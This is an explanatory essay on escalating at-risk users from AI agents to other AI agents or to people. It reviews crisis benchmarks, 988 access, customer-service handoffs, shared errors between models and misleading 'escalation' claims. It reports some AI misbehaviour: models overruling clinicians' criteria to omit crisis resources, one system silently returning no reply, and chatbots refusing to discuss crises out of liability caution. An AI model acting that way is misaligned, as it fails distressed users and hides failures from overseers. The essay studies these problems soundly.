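*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with users who showed signs of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and settled on a checklist for each conversation, with each item worth 1 to 20 points. Three AI judges then marked the replies, and their verdicts matched the clinicians' labels slightly better than those labels matched one another.

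The median model earned 82.5% of the available points for recognising the crisis, and the best earned 93.3%, but Llama 4 Maverick earned only 20.2%. A company that chose its receiving agent on price could easily end up with one that usually doesn't recognise a crisis.

A company can also add a separate system to detect danger. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe one they built that works with different chat models. A small model reads each new message together with the earlier conversation and flags possible harm. A second model then checks the flag to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms the danger, the software gives the chat model a crisis protocol to follow in its reply.

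In 400 simulated conversations, this safety layer flagged 92% of those that psychologists considered risky and did not flag 85% of those they considered safe. In 21% of the risky conversations, it raised its first flag at least two turns later than the psychologists would have, though they didn't always agree on when to flag a conversation.

The layer left alone 85% of safe conversations, but it would still raise many false alarms because most conversations are safe. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations involved real danger, the layer would find 92 of them but also flag about 15,000 safe ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the safe conversations in the test came from people's mental health stories, which look more like crises than questions about a delivery do. On a separate set of single messages, the layer left alone 98% of the safe ones, but even that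 rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

If a flag only changes what the AI writes next, a false alarm may do little harm, although Areias and colleagues didn't test how false alarms affect users. If every flag sends the conversation to a person, the company needs staff for thousands of extra conversations to find fewer than a hundred people in danger. This is a good reason to have an AI recipient review flagged conversations first, as long as it doesn't dismiss those where the user is in danger.

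### Passing cases up through AI tiers

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which AI agents sort medical cases in this way. One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another places agents with that expertise in up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each of these agents gives a risk level, a confidence score and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with advice. A final agent reads everything and decides.

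The system beat single models and other teams of agents on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. On the medical triage benchmark, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the next-best methods. This benchmark gives the system an ethical attitude, such as fairness or aversion to risk, and checks whether it picks the action that fits, so the score isn't the share of patients it would treat correctly. The models are now old, and newer ones might score higher.

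Six doctors then worked through 20 triage scenarios, first alone and then with access to the system's reasoning. The system got 8 right (40%) on its own and 12 right (60%) with the doctors' feedback, which corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. This is encouraging but could be chance, because if feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, all four changes would be corrections one time in 16. The doctors averaged 51.8% by themselves, so in this small test the system did worse than the doctors without their feedback and better with it.

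The right to refuse a case can also keep that case from the tier it needs. The second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases that the first tier tried to pass up, and the third accepted 70.1% of those from the second. At these average rates, a case that needed the top tier would get there about 60% of the time (0.850 × 0.701). Some refusals will have been correct, since a lower tier can try to pass up a case it could have handled. A company building such a system would have to check the refused cases to find out how many.

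The system also chooses all its agents at the start and can't add more later. If it treated Joan's message as a simple billing question, there might be no higher tier to send her to.

Kim and colleagues also removed one tier at a time, and safety fell most without the first. Putting the strongest models in the first tier was almost as safe as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest there was less safe. Starting with the strongest models is the opposite of the arrangement in *LEASH*, where a weak agent starts and a strong one takes over when needed. If Joan's supplier can afford only one very good model, triage may be the best place for it, because later tiers can't act on an oxygen machine that triage missed.

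The system also tended to request a human when its agents were confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. This makes sense, because high confidence that a patient is in serious danger is a reason to involve a doctor.

### Good replies and useful ones

Areias and colleagues also asked five psychologists to judge how the chat models responded to danger. The psychologists didn't know that they were comparing replies with and without the safety layer. The layer raised the estimated chance that they considered a response proper from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. It helped the weaker model much more, so a company that already uses a strong model should expect a smaller gain.

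These estimates are rough. The plausible range for GPT-5-chat without the layer ran from 28% to 86%, and the psychologists agreed only moderately on what counted as proper. Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, a health company. In the study, "proper escalation" means a reply that asks the right questions, offers suitable crisis services and treats the matter with the right urgency, without anyone taking over the conversation.

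OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its update to ChatGPT's default model had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This matters for transfers because the updated model became a destination for ChatGPT's safety router. OpenAI also published test scores, which give the share of replies that didn't break its rules:

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
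| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional dependence | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The gains on self-harm are real but less dramatic than the headline. Failures on the intent test fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7%. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so failures would be much rarer in ordinary conversations. It also used AI models to grade the replies. More importantly, a reply can follow every rule without helping the person reading it.

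DistressBench shows how often that happens:

| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable resources and next steps | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Models did well when they only had to avoid doing something wrong, but worse when they had to act. Rein and colleagues found that even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action on the clinicians' list, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations (12,824 of 36,337). The best-scoring model missed at least one action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

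About a third of responses to people in crisis were incomplete, but 94.5% of the 200 that the researchers examined still offered some route to human help. Applied to the whole test, that rate suggests that models offered no route at all in about 2% of the crises they recognised. In about 6%, the final reply contained no route, although some models had mentioned one earlier. Most of the incomplete responses gave advice that was too general or left something out.

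The models' overall scores ranged from 41.2% to 88.4%, with a median of 71.4%. Replies prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist, so this score doesn't show how a counsellor would do in a live chat. The best-scoring model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words, and fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. A longer reply has more chances to meet checklist items, but someone in distress may not read it all.

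Models didn't do better as the danger became more urgent, and they scored lower in conversations with several turns than in single exchanges (68.5% against 74.2%). Nearly all of those longer conversations had only three messages from the user. In a separate exercise, testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to provoke failures in one Google model, and 18 of the 20 conversations contained at least one violation. The most common violation was going along with the user too readily. Few real users try to do this, but some people in distress talk to a chatbot for hours.

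Rein and colleagues also gave 22 of the models pairs of replies and asked which was the better one to send. The models usually chose their own reply over one that met the clinicians' criterion, even though they could tell which reply met it once they had seen it. Many gave reasons for leaving out the crisis resources. Leaving them out might sometimes be right, because a list of phone numbers isn't always what a person in crisis needs.

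### Getting through to a person

A counsellor can help only the people who get through. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how well the 988 crisis line kept up with demand between July 2022 and September 2025. The line received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats in that period.

| Contact | Share that counsellors answered | Average wait for an answer, by month |
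|---|---|---|
| Calls | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Texts | About 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes |
| Chats | About 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes |

The figures for calls are impressive, given that monthly calls rose by 87%. Even so, with 460,264 calls in September 2025, an answer rate of 90% leaves about 46,000 unanswered, though some of those callers will have changed their minds or lost their connection. The figures for texts and chats varied much more. In mid-2024, volumes jumped, waits grew and answer rates fell.

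If a local centre doesn't answer a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, the line passes the person to a national backup centre. Local counsellors know more about nearby services, but reaching any counsellor is better than getting no answer. People who ask for help in Spanish stay in the first queue, however long the wait, because the backup centres work only in English.

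Human services also depend on staff and money. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories GAO interviewed had trouble recruiting or keeping counsellors, for reasons that included stress, pay and round-the-clock hours. A specialised 988 service for LGBTQ+ young people took 69,571 contacts in June 2025 and closed on 17 July, after its federal funding ran out. Congress has since restored the funding, but in March 2026 officials were still working out how to meet the requirements. A company that plans to refer users to a particular service has to keep checking that it is still operating.

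GAO measured access, not how well counsellors handled the conversations. Someone who reaches a counsellor after 30 seconds counts as a success, even if the counsellor is hurried or clumsy.

### When people take over from AI

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a person steps in. In August 2024, the Chinese shopping site Taobao ran an experiment with 647 customer service workers. It randomly assigned 302 to supervise an AI agent that handled simple chats, while they dealt with the harder ones themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats.

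A supervised chat could move from the AI agent to the worker in several ways. Monitoring software moved it when the request was beyond the agent, which the researchers call a technical escalation, or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful, which they call an emotional one. Workers could also step in before the software did. The researchers compared 11,069 supervised chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start:

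| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points, a weak result | 0.52 lower |
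| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

People repaired the technical failures, though this took some time. They did much worse with customers who were already upset. Workers who took over those chats replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

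Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these customers were beyond help and stopped trying. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that when customers feel strongly negative, "that rescue may not be effective at all". Pay may have added to the problem, because Taobao paid workers per chat for simple chats, so a long and careful rescue earned no more than a quick one. Workers were also handling about three chats at once on average.

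The comparison probably makes the rescues look somewhat worse than they were. By definition, every customer in the frustrated group had become upset or doubtful, while many of the matched customers who dealt with a person throughout had not. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy whoever answered. The comparison probably favors the chats that the AI agent finished alone, since those were likely easier than average. Customers still rated those chats lower, even though these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating.

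Joan's supplier should bring in human staff early. If its system waits until a customer is angry, staff get the case when it is hardest to repair. Waiting for anger would also miss Joan, because she is polite. A mention of medical equipment is a better trigger for a handoff than her tone.

Customers who never dealt with the AI agent also benefited in the experiment. Workers who supervised it paid more attention to their harder chats, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. The gain is small, but it is consistent with the common argument that AI in customer service frees people for the cases that need them. The supplier gets this benefit only if it keeps its human workers. According to the Tuck School of Business, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024, and later brought humans back because the AI struggled with complex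 problems.

AI can also help the person who receives the case. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) describes a WhatsApp crisis line in India where counsellors have been able to ask an AI assistant for a draft reply since March 2025. They can send the draft, change it or ignore it, and they remain responsible for what they send. Priya has the same kind of screen but can only correct the spelling.

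### What people do after a referral

The tests of AI replies give credit for naming a crisis service, but they can't show whether anyone contacts it. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 clinicians, researchers and advocates.

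Sixty percent of the respondents afterwards did something that research on crises supports: 22% used a coping technique, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had told them to. One person was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

If these accounts are right, 38% went on to talk to another person or seek professional help. No other study here comes as close to measuring how often people who turn to an AI go on to reach a human. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have rung a friend anyway. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot. People who gave up on AI may have been less likely to answer, and the survey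 could not include anyone who had died. Only four respondents said they had turned to AI because of active suicidal thoughts.

The accounts help explain why someone might want an AI recipient. About a third had no professional or friend available at the time, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter didn't want to be a burden. Transferring someone like this straight to a person could end the conversation. The experts still thought contact with other people was essential. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, warned that a chatbot can feed a compulsive need for reassurance.

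Ajmani and colleagues conclude that AI should serve as a bridge to people. An AI agent could ask whom the user might talk to tomorrow, help them work out what to say, or explain what happens when they ring a crisis line. They want chatbots to keep giving out helpline numbers, and cite earlier research that found that helplines reduce callers' immediate risk, but they argue that many people aren't ready to ring when the number appears.

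In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some chatbots refuse to discuss a crisis and paste in a hotline number mainly to protect their developers from lawsuits. This may discourage a teenager who has just opened up for the first time. They would rather have chatbots act like the teachers and religious leaders whom some communities train to spot a crisis. These helpers ask directly about the danger, stay with the person and look for a next step the person can manage.

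This is an argument rather than a new experiment, and it isn't independent support for the survey, because many of the same people wrote both papers. Several work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines, which would suit such a company. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but it may describe older chatbots better than current ones. In DistressBench, models didn't give blanket refusals even when users explicitly said they wanted to harm themselves.

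One AI system did worse, returning no reply in 7.5% of conversations. It gave no reply in 34.2% of those with an escalating pattern but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, so whatever was blocking its replies was reacting to the wrong thing. A test that checks only for harmful answers would count all of these missing replies as safe.

### Comparing AI and people directly

Most of the evidence on AI recipients concerns text, and most of the evidence on human ones concerns access:

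| Study | Who received the user | What it measured | Real users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | AI agents in tiers | Answers to test cases | No |
| Areias and colleagues | AI with a safety layer | Psychologists' ratings of replies | No |
| OpenAI | AI | Replies that broke no rules, as judged by AI | No |
| Rein and colleagues | AI | Replies against clinicians' checklists | No |
| GAO | Crisis counsellors | Answer rates and waits | Yes |
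| Wang and colleagues | AI agent, then a worker if needed | Ratings, repeat contacts and time taken | Yes, shoppers |
| Ajmani and colleagues | AI | What people said they did next | Yes, in crisis |

Better grading won't close this gap. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), had clinicians and an AI judge rate 90 simulated conversations for safety. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' consensus. AI can therefore grade this kind of text about as consistently as clinicians do. But the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were, and simulated conversations can't show whether a real person would pick up the phone.

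Of these studies, only the Taobao experiment compares how AI and people serve real users. It compares them as a shopper's first contact, and every transfer went from the AI agent to a person, so it can't show whether a second AI agent would have done better or worse. None of these studies sends similar people at risk to either an AI or a human recipient and follows both groups, and there may be no published field study that does.

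A company can estimate how well an AI recipient would have to perform to match human counsellors. Suppose crisis counsellors give good support to 95% of the people they answer (an invented figure). In the worst month for 988 chats, they answered about 70%, so 66.5% of everyone who tried to reach them would have received good support. An AI that answered everybody would have to give good support to 66.5% of them to match that, and to 94% to match the best month. Whether the AI would do better therefore depends on the hour and the length of the queue as well as the quality of the model. This calculation treats a bad reply and an unanswered chat as equally harmful, but a bad reply could be much worse.

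Joan's supplier could run its own fair trial. It would first block disconnection for every customer who mentions medical equipment at night, so that nobody's safety depended on which group they were in. It would then randomly send half of these customers to the duty agent and half to the on-call manager, and let anyone ask for the other. A month later, it would check whether each customer had a lasting arrangement for their supply and how many times they had had to explain their situation.

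If 4% of one group and 2% of the other still had no arrangement, the supplier would need about 1,100 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large supplier could manage that. Deaths are far too rare for a crisis service to compare in this way, but it could count how many people reached a counsellor and ask them a few days later whether the conversation had helped.

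## Whether an AI-to-AI transfer may count as escalation in a safety claim

Suppose Joan's supplier says on its website, "We escalate 90% of customers at risk." This is a safety claim, a statement that a system keeps a given risk low. Most of the customers in that 90% went from one AI agent to another. Some of those transfers could be real escalations by the definition above, because the recipient doesn't have to be a person. But the website's readers don't have that definition, so the claim could still mislead them.

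### The argument for counting it

The supplier could defend its sentence like this:

1. Escalation matters because it lowers the risk to the customer.
2. A better AI recipient can lower that risk.
3. So a transfer to a better AI recipient counts as an escalation.

A better AI recipient can lower the risk. OpenAI reported a large fall in bad replies to people in distress with its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, on which it worked with more than 170 mental health experts. A duty agent that can block a disconnection at eleven at night would do more for Joan than a human queue that opens at eight the next morning. But the supplier is making a claim about past transfers, so it has to show that its specialist agent lowered the risk for the customers it received.

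A measure can also lower risk without being an escalation. A rule against winter disconnections and a better triage agent both lower Joan's risk, but neither moves her case to anyone. People value escalation for reasons besides lower risk, such as reaching somebody who can make an exception or who has to answer for the result.

The argument does have a good practical point behind it, because counting only human handovers would reward the worse service. The supplier could improve its figure by sending Joan to Priya, who has no power to help her, but would get no credit for building the duty agent.

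### The argument against counting it

Critics can reply that readers take "escalated" to mean that the customer reached a person. They can also argue that a transfer to a second AI agent makes no one new responsible for the case, and that the second agent may share the first one's errors.

Different readers understand "escalation" differently. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis*, a guide for companies that build AI agents with its Copilot Studio software, defines it as passing the conversation to a human representative. Researchers often use the word in other ways. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes systems that "escalate from cheap to strong" models when the cheap model's answer is uncertain. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures "crisis escalation" by having an AI judge rate the text of a reply from 1 to 5, so a model can score well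 without passing the user to anyone.

A dashboard can also count human handovers that never took place. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a session counts as escalated once the agent starts a transfer, "whether the conversation transfers to a live agent or not". A manager who copies that number into a safety claim could easily mistake it for the number of people who spoke to staff.

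Customers who ask a company to escalate a complaint usually want a manager. The objection to calling an AI-to-AI transfer "escalation" is therefore strong for anything the public will read, and weaker for a technical paper that defines its terms.

The objection about answerability is true of many AI-to-AI transfers, but not all. The supplier is legally responsible for Joan's case before and after a transfer, whether the recipient is an AI or a person. But a transfer can change which named person has to act. If the on-call manager is responsible for every case the duty agent holds, a transfer to that agent makes someone new answerable. The objection is correct if nobody has that responsibility.

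### Ninety per cent of 1,000 users

Suppose the supplier's figure comes from 1,000 customers who really were at risk. All of these numbers are invented:

| What happened | Customers | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The triage agent flagged them | 900 | 90% |
| It sent them to a specialist AI agent | 700 | 70% |
| It sent them towards a person | 200 | 20% |
| The specialist later sent them towards a person | 70 | 7% |
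| They got through to a person | 216 | 21.6% |

The supplier tried to connect 270 customers (200 + 70) to a person, and 80% of the attempts worked, so 216 customers got through, a human-reach rate of 21.6%. "90% escalated" is true if escalation means any transfer after a flag, but a reader who took it to mean that a person had taken over would overestimate the human-reach rate more than fourfold.

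The supplier could also truthfully advertise that 80% of attempts to reach staff succeeded, or that 24% of flagged customers spoke to someone. Each percentage has a different denominator, and only the 21.6% is a share of everyone who was at risk.

Of the 784 customers who didn't reach a person, 630 stayed with the specialist agent, 54 didn't get through, and the triage agent never flagged the other 100. The specialist may have helped many of the 630. If it protected the electricity supply of 600 of them, the supplier should publish that result, because the claim "90% escalated" would be just as true if it had protected none.

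Transfers don't help the 100 customers whom the triage agent never flagged, so a better specialist, a shorter queue or a fully staffed night shift wouldn't help them either. A 10% miss rate may also be optimistic when people only hint at their trouble. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models on conversations with caregivers. The best detected 58.3% of explicit crisis signals, such as a statement about wanting to die, but only 31.2% of indirect ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. Those models are a year old, and the scores were provisional and came from an AI judge. But the gap between explicit and indirect signals still matters for Joan if she asks only about paying in instalments.

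### When both agents make the same mistake

Suppose the triage agent and the specialist each misjudge 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the specialist misjudges 60% of the cases that the triage agent misjudges, both are wrong in 6% (0.1 × 0.6).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

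both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both error rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so the 6% in the example requires a correlation of about 0.56.

Several teams have measured that correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and the errors in their written answers had a correlation of 0.25. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine AI judges from seven model families, on questions about what one sentence implies about another. On a mix of exam-style questions, Chen found 0.46 between models from different families and 0.53 within a family. Putting these correlations into the formula gives:

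| Correlation between errors | Both agents wrong | First agent's mistakes that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.53 (Chen, same family) | 5.8% | 58% |
| 0.56 (the invented example) | 6% | 60% |

The example is therefore somewhat pessimistic but plausible. None of these tests involved people at risk, so the correlation in real support conversations could be higher or lower.

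Even the 6% figure holds only if it is enough for one of the two agents to be right. If the specialist's judgement replaces the triage agent's, the specialist is wrong in 10% of cases, however independent it is, and the transfer gains nothing on average. The supplier benefits from a second opinion only if either agent can block a disconnection and neither can lift the block. This causes more false alarms, which staff then have to clear.

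The same arithmetic applies to the 100 customers nobody flagged. The supplier could have a second model read every conversation, including those the triage agent did not flag. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the second would find 90 of the 100. If it repeated 60% of the first one's mistakes, it would find 40. Finding 40 would still be worthwhile, but the supplier would have to check all conversations instead of transferring the flagged ones.

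Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (The 60% in the example is instead the chance that the second agent fails at all.) In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

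Kohli measures the loss in independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent judges. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. By the same formula, two agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If the specialist agrees with the triage agent that Joan is an ordinary late payer, the supplier shouldn't treat this as two people having checked her case.

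Buying the specialist from a different AI company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

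Adding more agents has a limit too. Chen gave 67 models the same competition maths problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. A system that passes a problem from model to model and returns one of their answers can't get those problems right, whichever answer it picks. Newer models will have solved many of them, but the same limit applies to any case that every model in a system gets wrong.

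One of the better reasons to have a person somewhere in the chain is that they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI agents, even if they make as many. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The human figures in both cases compare people with other people, though, rather than with AI agents, and a person who starts from an AI agent's draft may well adopt its mistake. Priya should therefore read Joan's own words before she sees the specialist's conclusion.

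A supplier can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The supplier could ask its agents whether it is safe to disconnect a given customer and, in a separate session, whether it is unsafe. The check misses agents that are consistently wrong. Two agents that wrongly call Joan's disconnection safe and deny that it is unsafe would pass.

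### Counting it under another name

The supplier can report AI-to-AI transfers separately, rather than counting them as escalations or leaving them out. It can publish the 700 transfers as "passed to a specialist AI agent" and the 216 as "reached a member of staff", with no combined total. OpenAI did something similar when it announced that ChatGPT would "route" sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

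Using a new name removes the objection about what readers understand, as long as the name includes the word "AI". A supplier that renamed its specialist agent "our care team" would face the same objection. A name that includes "AI" also lets the supplier take credit for a good AI recipient without pretending that it is a person.

One could object that the neutral name is unfair to the duty agent, which can block a disconnection and wake a manager but gets the same label as a "supervisor" that has only been prompted to sound senior. The supplier can address this by stating, alongside the name, what the agent can do and how its cases turned out. A customer would learn much more from those facts than from the word "escalation".

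The middle position is best for public claims. Inside the company, or in a report that defines the term beside the number, "escalation" is a reasonable word for a transfer to an AI agent that meets the conditions. The word should never cover all 700 transfers just because the triage agent flagged a risk.

### Copewell's 50 tests

A safety claim can depend heavily on what counts as "escalation". For example, *Copewell* (Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng, 2026) describes a mental wellness app in which four AI agents support users in different moods. A fifth, the Ethics Supervisor, watches every conversation and overrides the others when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The developers report that in internal tests the system detected all 30 crises, and that all 50 crisis escalations were appropriate.

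No person receives these cases. The Ethics Supervisor takes over from the other agents and sends a scripted message that expresses concern and links to the Find A Helpline directory. Only the user and the AI system can read the conversations, so nobody at the company could take on a case. In the terms used here, this is an AI-to-AI transfer followed by a referral.

Parts of the design are sensible. A fixed script can't say anything unexpected to someone who is suicidal, and many users will value the privacy. Yenikent and colleagues call their paper a design study, acknowledge that nobody independent has checked the tests, and state that Copewell is not a substitute for emergency help. But a reader who saw only "50 of 50 escalations correct" would probably think that 50 people had reached a human.

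Passing 30 out of 30 tests doesn't establish that a system rarely misses a crisis. A system that missed 10% of crises would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and one that missed 5% would do so about 21% of the time. At 95% confidence, no misses in 30 tests rules out only miss rates above about 9.5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss. If Copewell's true miss rate were near 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 users at risk would go unnoticed, the same as with Joan's supplier.

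This calculation also wrongly treats the tests as a random sample of real crises. Some of the 30 cases were checks for false alarms, in which a frustrated user was only exaggerating. Fewer than 30 were therefore real crises, and the paper doesn't give the exact number.

The 50 out of 50 figure has a similar problem. Twenty of the 50 cases tested whether the system would refuse to give medical advice, such as the dose of a medicine. A correct refusal is a good result, but it usually isn't a crisis escalation. Yenikent and colleagues also report that the system tended to treat exaggeration as a crisis and scored lowest on those cases, at 68%. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that every crisis escalation was appropriate.

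The system scored 72% on follow-up requests after a crisis, where it tended to continue the conversation when it should have urged the user to go to an emergency room. Yenikent and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both weaknesses. A fairer summary would be, "In 30 internal tests, the system recognised every crisis, but it also treated some exaggeration as a crisis. Users in crisis receive a scripted message and a helpline link. We have not measured how many contact a helpline."

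### Why avoiding people pays

Companies have reason to prefer the vaguer kind of claim, because many judge support systems by the containment rate, which rises when fewer conversations reach staff. For the 1,000 customers at risk, the containment rate is 78.4%, which includes the 100 whom nobody noticed and the 54 who never got through to staff.

Suppose the supplier then cuts its staff, and only 135 of the 270 attempts connect a customer to a person. The containment rate rises to 86.5%. The supplier can still advertise that it escalates 90% of customers at risk, although the service has become much worse for them.

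The US Postal Service had a version of this problem with an automated phone system that was meant to contain 80% of calls and reached 78% in the first eight months of the 2021 financial year. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), that rate was overstated because the Postal Service counted every caller who hung up before a transfer as contained, even if the system hadn't helped them. The inspectors couldn't tell how many of those callers had given up, since people also hang up once they have what they need. They recommended reporting completed and abandoned calls separately. They also noted that a high transfer rate is a good sign when a call needs a specialist.

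Microsoft advises companies that the "ideal goal" is to have fewer escalations to people. In one of its harmless examples, an agent can give the status of only one order at a time, so customers with several orders ask for a person, and the company should fix the agent. But a supplier that ranks topics by how often they lead to a human handover may well find bereavement and medical equipment near the top, and there the handover may be what the customer needs. Microsoft's dashboard has a separate category for escalations that a company intends under a business rule, such as one for large money transfers. Joan's supplier could use this category for handovers triggered by any mention of medical equipment, so that nobody treats them as faults.

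The way companies pay for AI agents can also discourage transfers to people. Intercom, a customer service software company, charges $0.99 when its AI agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer asks for no further help after the AI's last answer. If Joan reads an answer about payment plans and goes to bed, Intercom can charge her supplier after 24 hours of silence, but it charges nothing if she types "Can I speak to someone?"

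According to Fin's pricing page, a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an "assumed resolution". But by default, the agent passes customers to a person at no charge when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the charge for an assumed resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Someone like Joan, who is polite and worn out, might neither show frustration that the agent can detect nor come back.

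The incentive weakened in March 2026, when Intercom also began charging $0.99 each time Fin completes a procedure that a business designed to end in a handoff (*Understanding Fin outcomes*). If Joan's supplier writes a procedure that sends everyone with medical equipment to the duty manager, Intercom is paid each time Fin completes it. But the charge covers a handoff "to a human or a workflow", so the supplier can't use its bill to count how many people reached staff.

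In Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, a page for prospective buyers, the company accepts as a legitimate concern that some vendors count inactivity as a resolution. It advises buyers to ask what triggers a charge, and says Fin counts only cases where the customer's issue was "confirmed solved". But according to the company's own pricing pages, Fin also charges for assumed resolutions.

These prices and targets don't prove that any company deliberately keeps vulnerable people away from its staff. A supplier would save money by avoiding human conversations even if it paid for its AI agents by the month. It can reduce this pressure by excluding at-risk customers from its containment target and agreeing with its vendor on a price that is the same whether those customers end up with an AI agent or a person.

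### What a safety claim should report

A company that wants to make a claim about users at risk should publish these figures separately:

- How many users were at risk, and how the company estimated this.
- How many of them its system flagged.
- How many it transferred to another AI agent, what that agent could do, and who was responsible for its cases.
- How many it tried to connect to a person, how many got through, and how long they waited.
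- How many it referred to an outside service, and how many made contact, if the company knows.
- How many gave up or stopped replying.
- How things stood later, such as whether customers like Joan still had electricity a month on.

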